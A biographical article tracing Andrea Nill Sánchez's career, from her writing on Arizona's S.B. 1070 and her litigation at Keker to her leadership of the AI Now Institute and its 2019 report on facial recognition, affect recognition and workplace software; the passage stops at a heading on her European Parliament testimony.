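# Andrea Nill Sánchez: from immigration policy writing to executive director of the AI Now Institute

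## Education and immigration writing

Andrea Nill Sánchez is a lawyer and communications strategist who led the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of artificial intelligence, around 2019 and 2020, when it was part of New York University. She began her career as a bilingual spokesperson for a union, then worked in communications at the Immigration Policy Center. She next wrote about immigration for ThinkProgress, the news and commentary site of the Center for American Progress Action Fund (the advocacy arm of a progressive Washington think tank). She then attended Yale Law School and worked as a law clerk and trial attorney. After AI Now, she directed communications for the Justice Lab at Columbia University, and she is now a principal at the consulting firm Raben.

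Her early writing is credited under the names Andrea Nill, Andrea Christina Nill and Andrea Nill Sánchez, the last with or without the accent. The names don't follow a clear chronological order. Raw Story (2010) quoted one of her ThinkProgress articles and credited it to "Andrea Nill of Think Progress," while SourceWatch's *SB 1070*, a page on the Arizona immigration law, credits an article from about a week earlier to Andrea Nill Sanchez.

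Nearly all the information about her early years comes from two short professional biographies. Truthout's *Andrea Nill Sanchez* is an author page from her time at ThinkProgress, and Raben's *Andrea Nill Sánchez* comes from her present employer. Both say she was born in Guatemala, grew up in New York (upstate, according to Truthout) and earned a bachelor's degree from Cornell University. Truthout lists her subject as Political Science, with a concentration in Latin American Studies and Law and Society, while Raben lists Government. The difference is minor, since Government is Cornell's name for its political science department.

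Her first job was at the United Food and Commercial Workers, a union best known for organizing grocery and meatpacking workers. Raben describes her there as a Spanish-language spokesperson and bilingual communications specialist. She then became a communications associate at the Immigration Policy Center, a research group, where she founded the blog Immigration Impact. Truthout is the only source for this, as Raben doesn't mention the job. *Q&A Guide to Arizona's New Immigration Law*, which the center published after she had left, illustrates its approach. The guide covers questions a supporter of the law might ask, such as whether it would help police catch serious criminals, along with what the law would cost.

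Truthout's biography calls her an "Immigration Researcher/Blogger" at ThinkProgress, while Raben's calls her a "reporter" and commentator on Latino and immigrant issues. Truthout's older title seems to describe her work better, since she wrote openly argumentative pieces for an advocacy organization, though with some real reporting. Neither biography dates any of these three jobs. The earliest dated evidence is an article from April 22, 2010, which shows that she was at ThinkProgress by then.

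### What S.B. 1070 required

That article and a second one, from about a week later, are about S.B. 1070, which Governor Jan Brewer of Arizona signed on April 23, 2010. Its central provision required police to make a reasonable attempt to check the immigration status of anyone they dealt with and reasonably suspected of being in the country unlawfully. The law also made it a state crime for an immigrant to be in Arizona without federal registration papers. It barred cities and counties from limiting the enforcement of federal immigration law, let residents sue officials who did so, and set penalties for transporting or sheltering people in the country unlawfully.

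Supporters were frank about the law's purpose. In *Arizona Immigration Enforcement Law*, NumbersUSA, a group that favors lower immigration, quotes the law's stated aim of making "attrition through enforcement" the policy of every state and local agency. The idea is that steady enforcement will persuade people to leave, or not to come.

State Senator Russell Pearce sponsored the bill. Kris Kobach, a law professor who also worked for the Immigration Reform Law Institute, drafted much of it. The institute is the legal arm of the Federation for American Immigration Reform (FAIR), which campaigns against illegal immigration and for lower immigration overall.

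### Two articles for ThinkProgress

ThinkProgress published Nill's article *The Group Behind The Harshest Immigration Bill In America* on April 22, while Brewer was still deciding whether to sign the bill. (The archived copy has no byline; the credit and date come from SourceWatch.) Nill claimed that the bill came from a national legal campaign, and that such campaigns leave the places that join them with high costs and few results.

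She had good evidence for the first half of this from the campaign itself. Michael Hethmon, the institute's general counsel, had said that lawmakers from four other states had asked him how to do the same thing, and he called Arizona "the latest step in a fairly deliberate process." She also listed some of the institute's earlier work, including a suit against California educators for letting immigrant students attend school and several local bans on renting to undocumented immigrants. She noted that the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremist groups, called FAIR a hate group. The center repeated the charge six days later in *Hate Group Lawyer Drafted Arizona's Anti-Immigrant Law* (2010), dating the listing to 2007. That is an advocacy group's classification, and it has no bearing on whether the bill was lawful or would work.

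For the second half she gave four cases:

| Place | Measure | Cost she reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado | 2006 state laws denying services and requiring police enforcement | $2.03 million across 18 departments, with no undocumented immigrants identified after a year |
| Riverside, New Jersey (8,000 people) | Penalties for employing or renting to undocumented immigrants | $82,000 in legal fees |
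| Farmers Branch, Texas (30,000 people) | Rental ban | $3.2 million since September 2006, and perhaps $623,000 more in 2010 |
| Prince William County, Virginia | Police enforcement of immigration law | At least $14 million over five years, a projection that led supervisors to drop the plan |

Farmers Branch had spent more than $100 per resident on a rental ban that a federal judge had already ruled unconstitutional. The table is much better evidence that these laws are expensive than that they fail. Only the Colorado row includes a result, and a count of people identified would miss anyone who stayed away or left the state, which is the effect that believers in attrition hoped for. She also suggested that the institute stood to profit from the law, but offered little evidence beyond a report that Kobach charged about $300 an hour to train the officers of Sheriff Joe Arpaio, whom the Justice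 Department was then investigating over racial profiling.

She quoted the institute's description of itself as a public interest law organization but included no response to her specific charges. In the Los Angeles Times' *A voice for Arizona’s immigration law* (2010), Kobach defended the law, saying that "it was drafted to withstand every legal argument that can be thrown at it." By then he had lost rental-ban cases in Texas and Pennsylvania and was appealing both. He had won a California case over college tuition, and that case was before the state's Supreme Court.

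The second article was a scoop, or close to one. The version of S.B. 1070 that Brewer signed applied to any "lawful contact" with police, which could include contact with a witness or crime victim. Within days the legislature began replacing that phrase with "lawful stop, detention or arrest." At 9:43 p.m. on April 28, while the amendment was still in draft, Kobach (2010), in *One more change!*, asked Pearce for an addition that Hethmon had suggested. Kobach wrote that once "lawful contact" was removed, the bill needed the words "or any county or municipal ordinance." Police could then use violations of property codes ("cars on blocks in the yard") or rental codes (too many occupants) to "initiate queries as well." The legislature made the change.

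ThinkProgress then published *Email From Author Of Arizona Law Reveals Intent To Cast Wide Net* around April 30. Nill drew three conclusions from the email, some stronger than others.

Nill Sánchez's best point is that the ordinance language would "help offset" the loss of "lawful contact." Kobach himself wrote that when they took out that phrase, they needed to add the ordinance language. Nill Sánchez was also careful to note that an officer dealing with an ordinance violation would still need reasonable suspicion before checking anyone's status.

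She also wrote that a small group of Washington lawyers was making the decisions. The email does show Kobach and Hethmon settling the wording and Kobach telling Pearce to make sure it went in. But Pearce had been pushing immigration bills for years, and according to Kobach, Pearce asked for help with this one. Finally, she concluded that Kobach might have begun to doubt whether the bill was constitutional, since he was rewriting a phrase that he defended in the *New York Times* the next morning. That is possible, but he could also have thought the phrase was valid and still preferred a safer one.

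The article's full headline ended with the words "Against Latinos." Kobach mentions no ethnic group in the email, and Nill herself writes that the people affected would mostly be poor. In an update to the article, David Leopold, president-elect of the American Immigration Lawyers Association, asked whether Kobach knew of any study showing that unauthorized immigrants from Ireland or Canada tend to keep cars on blocks or overcrowd their apartments. His question is fair, and it makes the headline's inference plausible but does not prove it.

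The Daily Beast's *Author of Ariz. Law Uses Stereotype* summarized Nill Sánchez's story for a national audience, and Raw Story quoted her conclusion at length. The story may not have been exclusive. Tucson Weekly's *Immigration Law* (2010), relaying reporting by Evan Wyloge of the *Arizona Capitol Times*, said that Pearce had accidentally sent the email to a Tucson resident, and that it went from there to lawmakers and the press. Tucson Weekly also reported that Pearce and Kobach both declined to comment on whether the email was genuine. Pearce did defend the amendments as a whole, telling Raw Story's readers in a quoted statement that they were there to make clear that the bill "prohibits racial profiling in any form." Kyrsten Sinema, then a Democratic state representative, agreed that two of the changes made the bill clearer but called the one about ordinances "frightening."

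### The law review comment

"Latinos and S.B. 1070: Demonization, Dehumanization, and Disenfranchisement," in volume 14 of the *Harvard Latino Law Review*, is the fullest case against the law under any of her names. Harvard Law School lists it as a comment by Andrea Christina Nill, posted on January 4, 2012, alongside two other pieces on the same law. The listing gives no position for its author, and neither of her biographies mentions the comment. The attribution therefore rests on the name and the subject, which are a strong match but not confirmation.

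Nill argues that treating Latinos in general as suspect makes no sense even on its own terms, because only a small share of Mexicans and other Latinos in the United States are undocumented and most of the people under suspicion will have done nothing. She also argues that a public debate that demonizes Latinos as a group leaves Latino citizens and lawful residents with less respect, fewer rights and less freedom than their neighbors, while white citizens will never have to worry that police might stop them because of the color of their skin.

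One estimate from April 2010 put Arizona's unauthorized population at about 460,000. The state had some 6.4 million people, and roughly a third of them were Hispanic. Even if every unauthorized immigrant in Arizona had been Latino, more than three-quarters of the state's Latinos would have been there lawfully. That supports her point, although "small" understates a share that could be above 20 percent.

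This proportion also matters in law. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the likelihood of a person of Mexican ancestry being an alien was "high enough to make Mexican appearance a relevant factor" in an immigration stop, though not a sufficient one. Nill and the Court consider much the same fact but disagree about how high the likelihood must be for appearance to be relevant. It is easy to confuse the share of undocumented immigrants who are Latino, which is more than half, with the share of Latinos who are undocumented, which is less than half. An officer deciding whom to question needs the second number.

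### The defense of the law, and the courts

Supporters answered the profiling charge mainly by pointing to the text. Kobach noted that the original version forbade officers to rely "solely" on race, color or national origin, and that "reasonable suspicion" was a familiar standard with decades of case law behind it. Others leaned on "lawful contact" itself. Salon (2010) described defenders, Ramesh Ponnuru of *National Review* among them, who held that police could demand papers only after such contact, so that the law couldn't amount to profiling. Salon's reply was that they were picturing a bigoted officer stopping people at whim, when profiling also works through the ordinary structures that guide police. (By then the legislature had dropped the phrase anyway.)

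Opponents had objected to the word "solely," which seemed to allow race as one reason among several, and the amendment removed it. The new text barred any consideration of race "except to the extent permitted by the United States or Arizona Constitution." Kevin Johnson, dean of the law school at the University of California, Davis, thought this exception undid most of the ban. Johnson (2011), in *A Case Study of Color-Blindness*, pointed out that *Brignoni-Ponce* permits officers to consider race as one factor and that Arizona's Supreme Court had agreed. He adds in a footnote that in 2000 the federal appeals court that covers Arizona ruled that officers near the Mexican border could not count Latino appearance at all. The exception was therefore narrower in practice than it appeared, at least in that region, but the amended text still fell well short of a ban on profiling "in any form."

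The other main defense of S.B. 1070 was that it only mirrored federal law, so it could hardly be unconstitutional. Johnson answered that the state law criminalized some conduct that federal law did not. It also required local police to enforce immigration rules, whereas the federal government sets its own priorities and supervises the local officers who help.

The courts tested the second defense first. The Justice Department sued Arizona in July 2010, arguing that the state had intruded on a federal power. Johnson notes that the department deliberately avoided the issue of racial profiling. Judge Susan Bolton blocked the main provisions the day before they would have taken effect, and an appeals court upheld her order. The Supreme Court decided *Arizona v. United States* on June 25, 2012. The Nation's *How Will Arizona’s Anti-Immigrant Law Be Implemented Now?* reported that the Court found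 three of the four provisions under review unconstitutional. Those three made it a state crime to lack federal registration papers, made it a crime for unauthorized immigrants to seek work, and let police arrest without a warrant people they believed to be deportable. The Court let the fourth provision, the status check, stand.

Kobach was wrong about three of the four provisions, but the one he had been adjusting in his email survived. The federal case had never raised discrimination, so the ruling did not address Nill's argument.

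Civil rights groups made that argument in a separate lawsuit and sought the kind of evidence she had used in 2010. In July 2012 Common Dreams' *Emails Show Racist Motivation Behind Arizona Immigration Law* (2012) printed passages from Pearce's emails, including one about "importing leper colonies." Pearce denied that he was racist or that the emails showed any intent to discriminate. In December 2013 Bolton gave the challengers access to more of the correspondence between legislators and the law's supporters, two of whom had claimed that it was confidential, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge allows access to emails about Arizona immigration law* (2014). By then the challengers had a more specific theory than hers. They argued that the law was meant to shield Arpaio's immigration patrols, and cited a November 2009 message in which Kobach told Pearce that he was helping to defend the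 sheriff's office against the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Fox News' *Critics say that Arizona's immigration law aimed to protect Arpaio's patrols*.

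## Legal training, litigation and civic work in San Francisco

Nill Sánchez left immigration writing to earn a law degree at Yale. She then clerked for Judge Edgardo Ramos of the Southern District of New York, a federal trial court in Manhattan. Law clerks research cases and help judges draft opinions. She also worked as a trial attorney at Keker, Van Nest & Peters, a litigation firm in San Francisco. Her biography at Raben, her employer, is the source for the degree and the clerkship, and it gives no dates for any of these events.

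Other records narrow the dates. She was still publishing at ThinkProgress at the end of April 2010, and an American law degree normally takes three years, so she probably graduated in 2013 or later. *Cisco Systems Inc. v. Arista Networks Inc* (Lee, 2017), a short report in the *Daily Journal*, a California legal newspaper, names her on Keker's team for a trial that ended in December 2016. The counsel list in the Supreme Court of California's *In re Roy Butler* (2018) also lists her with the firm. She was running AI Now by about 2019.

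According to Raben, she helped develop "winning arguments" at Keker for three unnamed clients: a prisoner "seeking to reform California's parole system," "a tech industry underdog facing off with a Fortune 500 company," and a Guatemalan woman with three children who was seeking asylum. The first two are very likely Roy Butler and Arista Networks, an inference based on how closely they fit Raben's descriptions. The account of the asylum case rests only on Raben's biography, and the federal government keeps asylum applications confidential.

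### Cisco v. Arista

Cisco sued Arista, a competitor based in Santa Clara, in December 2014. Both companies make network switches, which direct traffic between computers. Engineers control a switch by typing text commands, and Cisco claimed that it held a copyright in its commands and that Arista had infringed it. Including a patent claim, the case was worth $335 million.

Arista's lawyers called witnesses from HP, Juniper Networks and Dell, who testified that companies across the industry used the same commands and that Cisco had never objected. Copyright covers creative work, and the defense wanted the jury to see the commands as something more like a trade's common vocabulary. It worked. In December 2016 the jury found that Arista had a valid defense to the copyright claim and had not infringed the patent. (A valid defense means that Arista wasn't liable. It doesn't mean that Arista copied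 nothing.)

Lee lists Nill Sánchez as one of twelve defense lawyers, all from Keker. Robert Van Nest, who led them, said that seven lawyers had handled witnesses in front of the jury because two weeks of the same lawyer is "pretty boring." Lee doesn't say whether she was one of the seven, and nothing connects her with a particular argument. Van Nest also called the lawsuit "purely a move to prevent competition." That remark and Raben's "underdog" both reflect the winning side's view of the case.

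Cisco asked Judge Beth Labson Freeman to overturn the verdict, and the case later went to a federal appeals court. By late August 2018, before that court had ruled, Cisco and Arista had agreed to end all their disputes, including an antitrust suit that Arista had brought against Cisco. They also agreed to ask Freeman to cancel the 2016 judgment.

Freeman no longer had jurisdiction while the appeal was pending, so Cisco and Arista asked her to state that she would cancel the judgment if the appeals court sent the case back. In their *Joint Motion for an Indicative Ruling to Vacate Judgment* (2018), filed on September 4, they argued that canceling the judgment would harm nobody else, because the dispute was too specific to Cisco's commands for other companies to make much use of the result. They also described the judgment as one "that the parties agree is no longer warranted."

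That sentence was part of a bargain, so it is poor evidence that the jury got the case wrong. Still, Arista had agreed to give up the judgment it won. Raben's phrase "winning arguments" fairly describes the trial, which is the only part of the case where a record shows her involvement. The Keker lawyers named on the 2018 motion are Van Nest and two senior colleagues.

### In re Butler

Roy Butler pleaded guilty to second-degree murder and received a sentence of 15 years to life in 1988. This indeterminate sentence has a minimum but no fixed end, and a parole board decides whether and when to release the prisoner. California once used such sentences for most felonies, but in 1976 it moved most crimes to fixed terms and kept indeterminate sentences for murder and some other serious offenses. The test for parole is whether the prisoner would pose an unreasonable risk of danger to society.

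Butler became eligible for parole in 1997, but the Board of Parole Hearings denied him parole that year and at several later hearings. In December 2012, acting without a lawyer, he filed a habeas corpus petition, which asks a court to decide whether someone's imprisonment is lawful.

Part of his complaint was about his "base term," the number of years the Board's regulations assigned to a crime. For murder, the Board looked this up on a grid. One axis described how the victim died, from "indirect" causes to "severe trauma," and the other the victim's relationship to the prisoner. Each cell held three numbers. For a second-degree murder in which the prisoner killed directly and already knew the victim, the numbers were 17, 18 and 19 years. The Board used the middle number unless it found aggravating or mitigating circumstances, then added time for factors such as the use of a firearm. Other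 convictions could make the resulting date later, and credits earned in prison could make it earlier. A prisoner could not leave before that date, even if the Board thought it safe to release him.

The Board did the calculation only after finding a prisoner suitable for parole, so a prisoner it kept rejecting never got a figure. Butler filed his petition about 24 years after his conviction. The court's opinion doesn't include his base term, but if his crime belonged in the 17-to-19-year cell, he had passed the cell's highest figure, before any additions, about five years earlier. He argued that the Board's delay violated both the state and federal constitutions.

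The Court of Appeal appointed a lawyer for Butler and split the case in two. In one half, he challenged the Board's latest refusal to parole him. He won and left prison in June 2014. The other half, which concerned base terms, ended in a settlement in December 2013. The Board agreed to calculate base terms at each prisoner's first parole hearing, or at the next one for prisoners who had already had their first. It also agreed to write this into its regulations, but it never issued the new regulations.

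Meanwhile, new rules let prisoners leave as soon as the Board found them suitable, whatever their base terms, if they had committed their crimes when young or if they were at least 60 and had served at least 25 years. Senate Bill 230, in force from January 2016, then ended the role of base terms for everyone else, so a prisoner needed only to serve the minimum set by statute and be suitable for parole. The bill also deleted an instruction to set "uniform terms" for similar crimes, which was the Board's reason for having a grid.

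The Board asked the Court of Appeal to release it from the settlement, but the court refused in July 2016. It held that the new laws didn't conflict with the agreement and that calculating base terms was necessary to protect life prisoners from unconstitutionally long punishment.

The Supreme Court of California unanimously reversed that ruling on April 2, 2018, in an opinion by Justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Butler's lawyers had argued that a court could modify such an order only if it conflicted with current law. Cuéllar answered that a material change in the facts or the law is enough. Both sides had agreed to the settlement on the assumption that base terms helped determine release dates, but they no longer did.

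The constitutional issue was harder. Cuéllar accepted that the state may not hold a life prisoner for a period grossly out of proportion to the crime. In 1975, when most felonies carried indeterminate sentences, the same court had required the parole authority to guard against this by fixing a maximum term for every prisoner. But in 2005 the court held that this requirement did not apply to the smaller group of serious offenders who still receive such sentences. Any of them who thinks his imprisonment has become excessive can challenge it in court.

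Cuéllar also thought base terms were the wrong way to judge whether a punishment is excessive. They set the minimum time a prisoner had to serve, while the constitutional limit concerns the maximum. And a two-factor grid leaves out much of what courts weigh, such as the offender's age, criminal record and state of mind.

Butler's lawyers also argued that the court should dismiss the Board's case because the Board had willfully violated the settlement. The court didn't rule on this because the lawyers had raised it only as a reason not to take the case, and had not properly asked the court to decide it.

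J. Anthony Kline, a retired presiding justice of the Court of Appeal, attacked the decision in the *Daily Journal* in May 2025. He had concurred in the opinion that the Supreme Court reversed (At the Lectern, *Supreme Court parole decision faulted for enabling mass incarceration*, 2025), so he is not a neutral critic. Kline argues that parole now depends on unreliable predictions of dangerousness, so people who committed the same crime in the same circumstances can serve very different terms. He also holds the court partly responsible for overcrowded prisons, because it approved the Board's refusal to recognize constitutional limits on its power to punish.

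The first criticism describes the system well, and it drew unlikely support from Ron Matthias, a retired state lawyer who specialized in homicide appeals. He wrote to the paper to agree that sentencing should be uniform. But it was the legislature that deleted the instruction about uniform terms, and Kline's own headline calls for "a legislative solution."

Under the old rules, a base term could only delay the release of someone the Board had already found suitable, so abolishing base terms doesn't by itself keep anyone in prison longer. Kline's argument about overcrowding works only if prisoners and courts would have used base terms as a benchmark to show that a sentence had gone on too long. That isn't far-fetched, and it is close to what the Court of Appeal had in mind in 2016. Cuéllar's opinion still partly allows this use, since prisoners may work out their own base terms and submit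 them to the Board.

The opinion lists Nill Sánchez as one of six Keker lawyers for Butler. Her colleague Sharif Jacob argued the case. If Butler is the prisoner in Raben's biography, "winning" is an overstatement. He won a settlement and his freedom in 2013 and 2014, when she may not yet have joined the firm. The 2016 ruling is the victory most likely to fall within her time there, but the Supreme Court reversed it. Butler stayed free because his parole didn't depend on the settlement.

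### Civic work

Raben's biography also lists three civic positions. One of them, a seat on the board of the Giffords Law Center to Prevent Gun Violence, appears to be current. The Giffords Law Center also includes her in its own list of directors, alongside Sari Horwitz and Ismail Ramsey. Giffords (2026) announced those two as new board members in March 2026, so the list probably dates from then or later.

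Raben is the only source for the other two. Nill Sánchez was a commissioner on the San Francisco Human Rights Commission. The mayor appoints up to 11 commissioners, according to the commission's *Commission Meetings and Information*. They help develop policy for a city agency of the same name, which investigates and mediates discrimination complaints, among other duties listed in its *Agency Overview*. Raben doesn't say when she served or what she worked on.

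She also co-chaired the bias subcommittee of the Criminal Justice Task Force, which the city's bar association set up in 2015, after the police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. The task force's thirty-two members included prosecutors, public defenders, judges and police, according to *Criminal Justice Task Force* (Woo and Meyer, 2016).

The subcommittee spent months reading court settlements with other police departments and the report of a presidential task force on policing, and met with San Francisco's police chief. By spring 2016 it had draft recommendations in four areas, as Traun and Chatfield (2016), in *Criminal Justice Task Force*, report:

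- training officers to recognize unconscious associations that distort their judgment of people and threats
- updating the rules on using force and reporting it
- making disciplinary proceedings more transparent
- changing how the department recruits and employs officers

On recruitment, Woo and Meyer add that the subcommittee had looked at whether minimum hiring requirements could help bring in more "culturally competent recruits."

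None of these accounts mentions Nill Sánchez. The drafts also predate the first dated evidence of her at Keker by several months, so the subcommittee may have written them before she joined. Her role does show that she had worked on police bias before she argued to the European Parliament that biased police records corrupt predictive software.

It is hard to trace what became of the drafts. The Bar Association of San Francisco lists task force letters on Tasers, body cameras and data collection, but no separate report on bias. The clearest progress was on the use of force. In December 2016 the city's Police Commission approved a policy stricter than the Constitution requires. It banned officers from shooting at moving vehicles and from using a neck hold that restricts blood flow to the brain. Julie Traun of the bar association helped negotiate the policy with the police union, which opposed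 both bans.

In May 2019 the police reported a full year without a police shooting and a 30 percent fall in the use of force, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco's *Shaping Criminal Justice Reform Locally*. The police chief credited the policy together with new training in calming tense situations and handling crises. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the policy and the training, or rule out other causes.

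Work on bias training moved more slowly, and in 2019 members of the task force were still on a police working group looking for better methods. In the Bar Association of San Francisco's *Letter to Mayor Breed Regarding Police Reform* (June 2020), the task force complained that many of the department's general orders were decades out of date and that a systematic review was "only getting underway now." By then Nill Sánchez had left for New York and the AI Now Institute.

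## Leading the AI Now Institute, and later posts

The AI Now Institute was about two years old when Nill Sánchez joined it. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University in 2017 and described it as the first university research center devoted to AI's social significance. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) divides the institute's research into four areas: labor and automation, rights and liberties, bias and inclusion, and safety and critical infrastructure. The staff published studies and guides for advocates, ran workshops, and held a free public symposium every year. More than 1,000 people registered for the 2018 symposium.

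Before Nill Sánchez joined, AI Now had worked on her earlier subject, immigration, by co-hosting a workshop on how the Trump administration was using data collection and machine learning to target immigrants.

In 2018 both founders also worked for large technology companies, Crawford at Microsoft Research and Whittaker at Google. Whittaker left Google in 2019, after she and her colleagues organized against harmful uses of AI and workplace abuses.

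### Arrival and duties

The December 2018 report does not list Nill Sánchez among its ten authors, but this is only weak evidence that she hadn't arrived, since staff members may not all have been authors. On October 2, 2019, she chaired a panel at AI Now's symposium, and a student reviewer in Pratt Institute's *Event Review* (2019) calls her the "incoming Executive Director." By late February 2020 she was speaking to the press as executive director. She took up the post between those dates, probably before the end of 2019, because AI Now's December 2019 report lists her as an author.

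The only description of her duties comes from Raben, which says she "helped drive narrative change" about AI's effects, especially on people of color. Raben is a communications firm, and its description emphasizes that side of the job. Executive directors usually also handle budgets, hiring and fundraising, and she may well have done so, but the surviving evidence covers only her public work: a panel, a press statement, a radio interview and a parliamentary hearing.

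She shared the leadership with Crawford and Whittaker, who were still co-directors in October 2019 and opened the symposium. When a House committee held a hearing on facial recognition in January 2020, Whittaker (2020) described the institute's work in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*.

Others directed the research. Rashida Richardson, director of policy research, designed and coordinated the work on law, policy and civil rights, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Rashida Richardson*. Nill Sánchez drew on Richardson's study of police data when she testified to the European Parliament in February 2020. Amba Kak had joined in September 2019 as director of global policy and programs, according to InfluenceWatch. Jason Schultz came from the university's law school. Sarah Myers West, a postdoctoral researcher, had led a study of how discrimination inside AI companies and bias in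 their products reinforce each other. Deborah Raji was another of Nill Sánchez's co-authors on the 2019 report.

The panel that Nill Sánchez chaired, "AI and the Police State," was close in subject to her earlier writing on immigration policy. Marisa Franco, the director of the Latino advocacy group Mijente, said Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relies on local police and technology companies to meet its arrest and deportation goals. In 2010, Arizona had tried to make its police do much the same job. Franco named Amazon and the data-analysis company Palantir as targets of Mijente's campaign.

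Ruha Benjamin, a Princeton professor, talked about software that estimates whether a defendant awaiting trial will commit another crime. She argued that such systems do what police departments want, which is to make racially targeted policing look neutral, so they aren't really flawed. This claim about motive is harder to prove than the claim that the data are biased, because software can reproduce a biased record even if nobody intends it to. The third panelist, the statistician Kristian Lum, had studied how algorithms amplify discrimination in policing. Pratt's reviewer doesn't record anything Nill Sánchez said.

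### The AI Now 2019 Report

AI Now published its next annual report on December 12, 2019. *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) lists Nill Sánchez tenth of 16 authors. The names are in nearly alphabetical order, so her position doesn't indicate how much she contributed, and the list doesn't show who wrote which part.

The 100-page report surveys the year's research and events. It reviews new work on the harms of AI and then examines the groups that were resisting it: who had joined together, what research and arguments they used, and what tactics they tried. AI Now had asked a year earlier who is responsible when AI systems hurt people, and in this report it asked who had done anything about it.

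Crawford and colleagues concluded that "community groups, workers, journalists, and researchers," rather than corporate ethics statements, had been primarily responsible for pressing companies and governments to set limits on AI. They also concluded that AI was widening inequality by giving more information and control to people who already had power.

Crawford and Whittaker had described many of the year's campaigns in their symposium talk, which the institute published as *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019). San Francisco banned facial recognition in May 2019 after a campaign by local groups, and two more cities followed. In Lockport, New York, students and parents protested against a facial recognition system in their schools, and the district paused it. A coalition in New York City pushed Amazon to abandon a planned second headquarters in Queens, though its members objected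 to the company's tax incentives and labor practices as well as its technology.

These cases show that outside pressure sometimes worked. To support "primarily," the authors would also need to look for limits that companies or governments adopted without a campaign, and a study of resistance is unlikely to include many of those. They also credited researchers, a group that includes themselves. The negative half of the finding has stronger support. In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues cited studies showing that ethics commitments have little measurable effect on how developers build software unless someone can enforce them.

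The 2019 report makes 12 recommendations. On three subjects it is useful to set them beside those of the year before:

| Subject | December 2018 | December 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affect recognition (software that claims to detect emotions, personality or mental health, usually from faces) | Strict regulation | A ban in important decisions, such as hiring, insurance pricing and assessing patients' pain; companies should stop deploying it in the meantime |
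| Facial recognition | Strict regulation, and a right for communities to refuse it | A halt in sensitive areas, including policing, education and employment, until the risks are fully studied and adequate rules exist |
| Government use | More powers for the agencies that oversee each sector; suppliers should waive trade secrecy | Public disclosure of deals with technology companies; biometric privacy laws that also bind government; broader Algorithmic Impact Assessments |

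The case against affect recognition is mostly scientific. The recommendation calls the technology's foundations "contested," while the summary says it has "no sound scientific basis." Crawford and Whittaker relied on a large review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. It was about reading emotions from facial movements, so it doesn't directly test the claims about personality or mental health. But "contested" is enough to support the proposal to keep the software out of decisions that can leave someone without a job or medical care, because a disputed method is a poor basis for such decisions.

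The argument about facial recognition is different, because the technology can work. In their talk, Crawford and Whittaker said that even a perfectly accurate system would do unequal harm, since police already watch and arrest some groups more than others. Crawford had written that such systems are "dangerous when they fail, and harmful when they work." If that is right, more study seems unlikely to settle much, and the argument supports a permanent ban in policing more than a pause. The authors partly address this by asking that affected communities have the power to reject the technology. They don't weigh the drawbacks of a halt, such as making it harder for police to identify suspects or missing people.

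The authors' main worry about government use of AI was that agencies were adopting it for surveillance, often through private companies, faster than lawmakers could regulate it. Amazon had partnerships with more than 400 police departments to promote Ring, its doorbell camera, and the police got a portal for Ring videos in return. Few laws covered such arrangements. Illinois already let people sue private companies for almost any unauthorized collection of biometric data, such as face scans, and the authors wanted other states to copy that law and extend it to government.

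They also wanted Algorithmic Impact Assessments, which already covered bias, discrimination and due process, to cover climate, health and the displacement of people from their neighborhoods. AI Now had proposed that agencies carry out these public reviews of an automated system's likely harms before adopting it.

Michigan's MiDAS system shows why such a review could be useful. The state installed it to detect unemployment benefit fraud and dismissed its whole fraud detection division. According to the AI Now Institute, MiDAS was wrong 93 percent of the time and falsely accused more than 40,000 people, though Pratt's reviewer puts the number at over 20,000. An assessment of who would check the system's accusations could have exposed the problem early. It isn't obvious that adding climate and displacement to the list would have helped.

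Several other recommendations concern labor. The report recommended that workers be able to contest the software that manages them, with help from unions, and that engineers know what their code is for, so that they could object to harmful uses. The latter was close to what Whittaker had been fighting for at Google. The Next Web presented the report with the words "Welcome to 1984."

### Press and radio

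Nill Sánchez's clearest press statement from these years is about work schedules. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported on software that large retailers and restaurant chains use to set their employees' hours. The software tracks employees' time and activity to cut labor costs. Neatorama's *When An Algorithm Determines Your Schedule* (2020) summarized the article on February 25 of that year.

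She told Motherboard that the inner workings of these systems are "largely shrouded in corporate secrecy," which gives corporations more power at the expense of workers and the public. She called secrecy "a structural characteristic of the AI industry in general" and said it makes it harder to learn how companies use the technology, to regulate it, or to obtain redress. The quotation appears in the AI Now Institute's *Here's What Happens When an Algorithm Determines Your Work Schedule*.

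Motherboard's reporting fits her complaint, since its reporters had to learn about the system from the outside, through press releases, public statements and interviews with employees. She didn't say in her statement how much companies should disclose. AI Now's 2018 proposal on trade secrecy covered only software sold to government, so it wouldn't apply to a supermarket. To challenge a bad schedule, a cashier would probably get more help from knowing what data the software uses and what it is designed to minimize than from seeing its source code. The 2019 report comes closer to an answer, because it proposes that workers and employers agree on standards. Nill Sánchez would have known that approach from her first job, at a union that represents grocery workers.

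Nill Sánchez returned to the subject of immigration on March 29, 2020, when Julio Ricardo Varela interviewed her for Latino Rebels (2020) about the use and misuse of AI in immigration enforcement.

None of her known statements from 2019 and 2020 concerns AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or the loss of human control over AI.

### Departure and later posts

The Latino Rebels interview is also the latest dated evidence that Nill Sánchez was executive director. Richardson had left by July 16, 2020, when Rutgers Law School (2020) welcomed her as AI Now's former director of policy research. In an undated social media post, the AI Now Institute announced that Whittaker would lead it as faculty director, alongside Mariah Peebles as managing director. According to InfluenceWatch, Kak became co-executive director in September 2022, shortly after AI Now became independent.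 Nill Sánchez therefore left between the end of March 2020 and September 2022, most likely before Whittaker and Peebles took over. Kak and Myers West, two of her former colleagues, are now AI Now's co-executive directors.

Her next known job was communications and public affairs director at Columbia University's Justice Lab, a research center on criminal justice. Raben says she brought the lab's research to the *New York Times*, *USA Today* and the *New York Daily News*, but doesn't identify any articles or give dates.

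She then joined Raben itself, a public affairs firm. In June 2026 its website still listed her as a principal and regional lead in New York. She works in the strategic communications practice, where she leads teams that plan and run campaigns for clients. The firm says she has worked on issues including racial equity, criminal justice, immigration, labor rights and technology policy.

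## Testimony to the European Parliament on predictive policing

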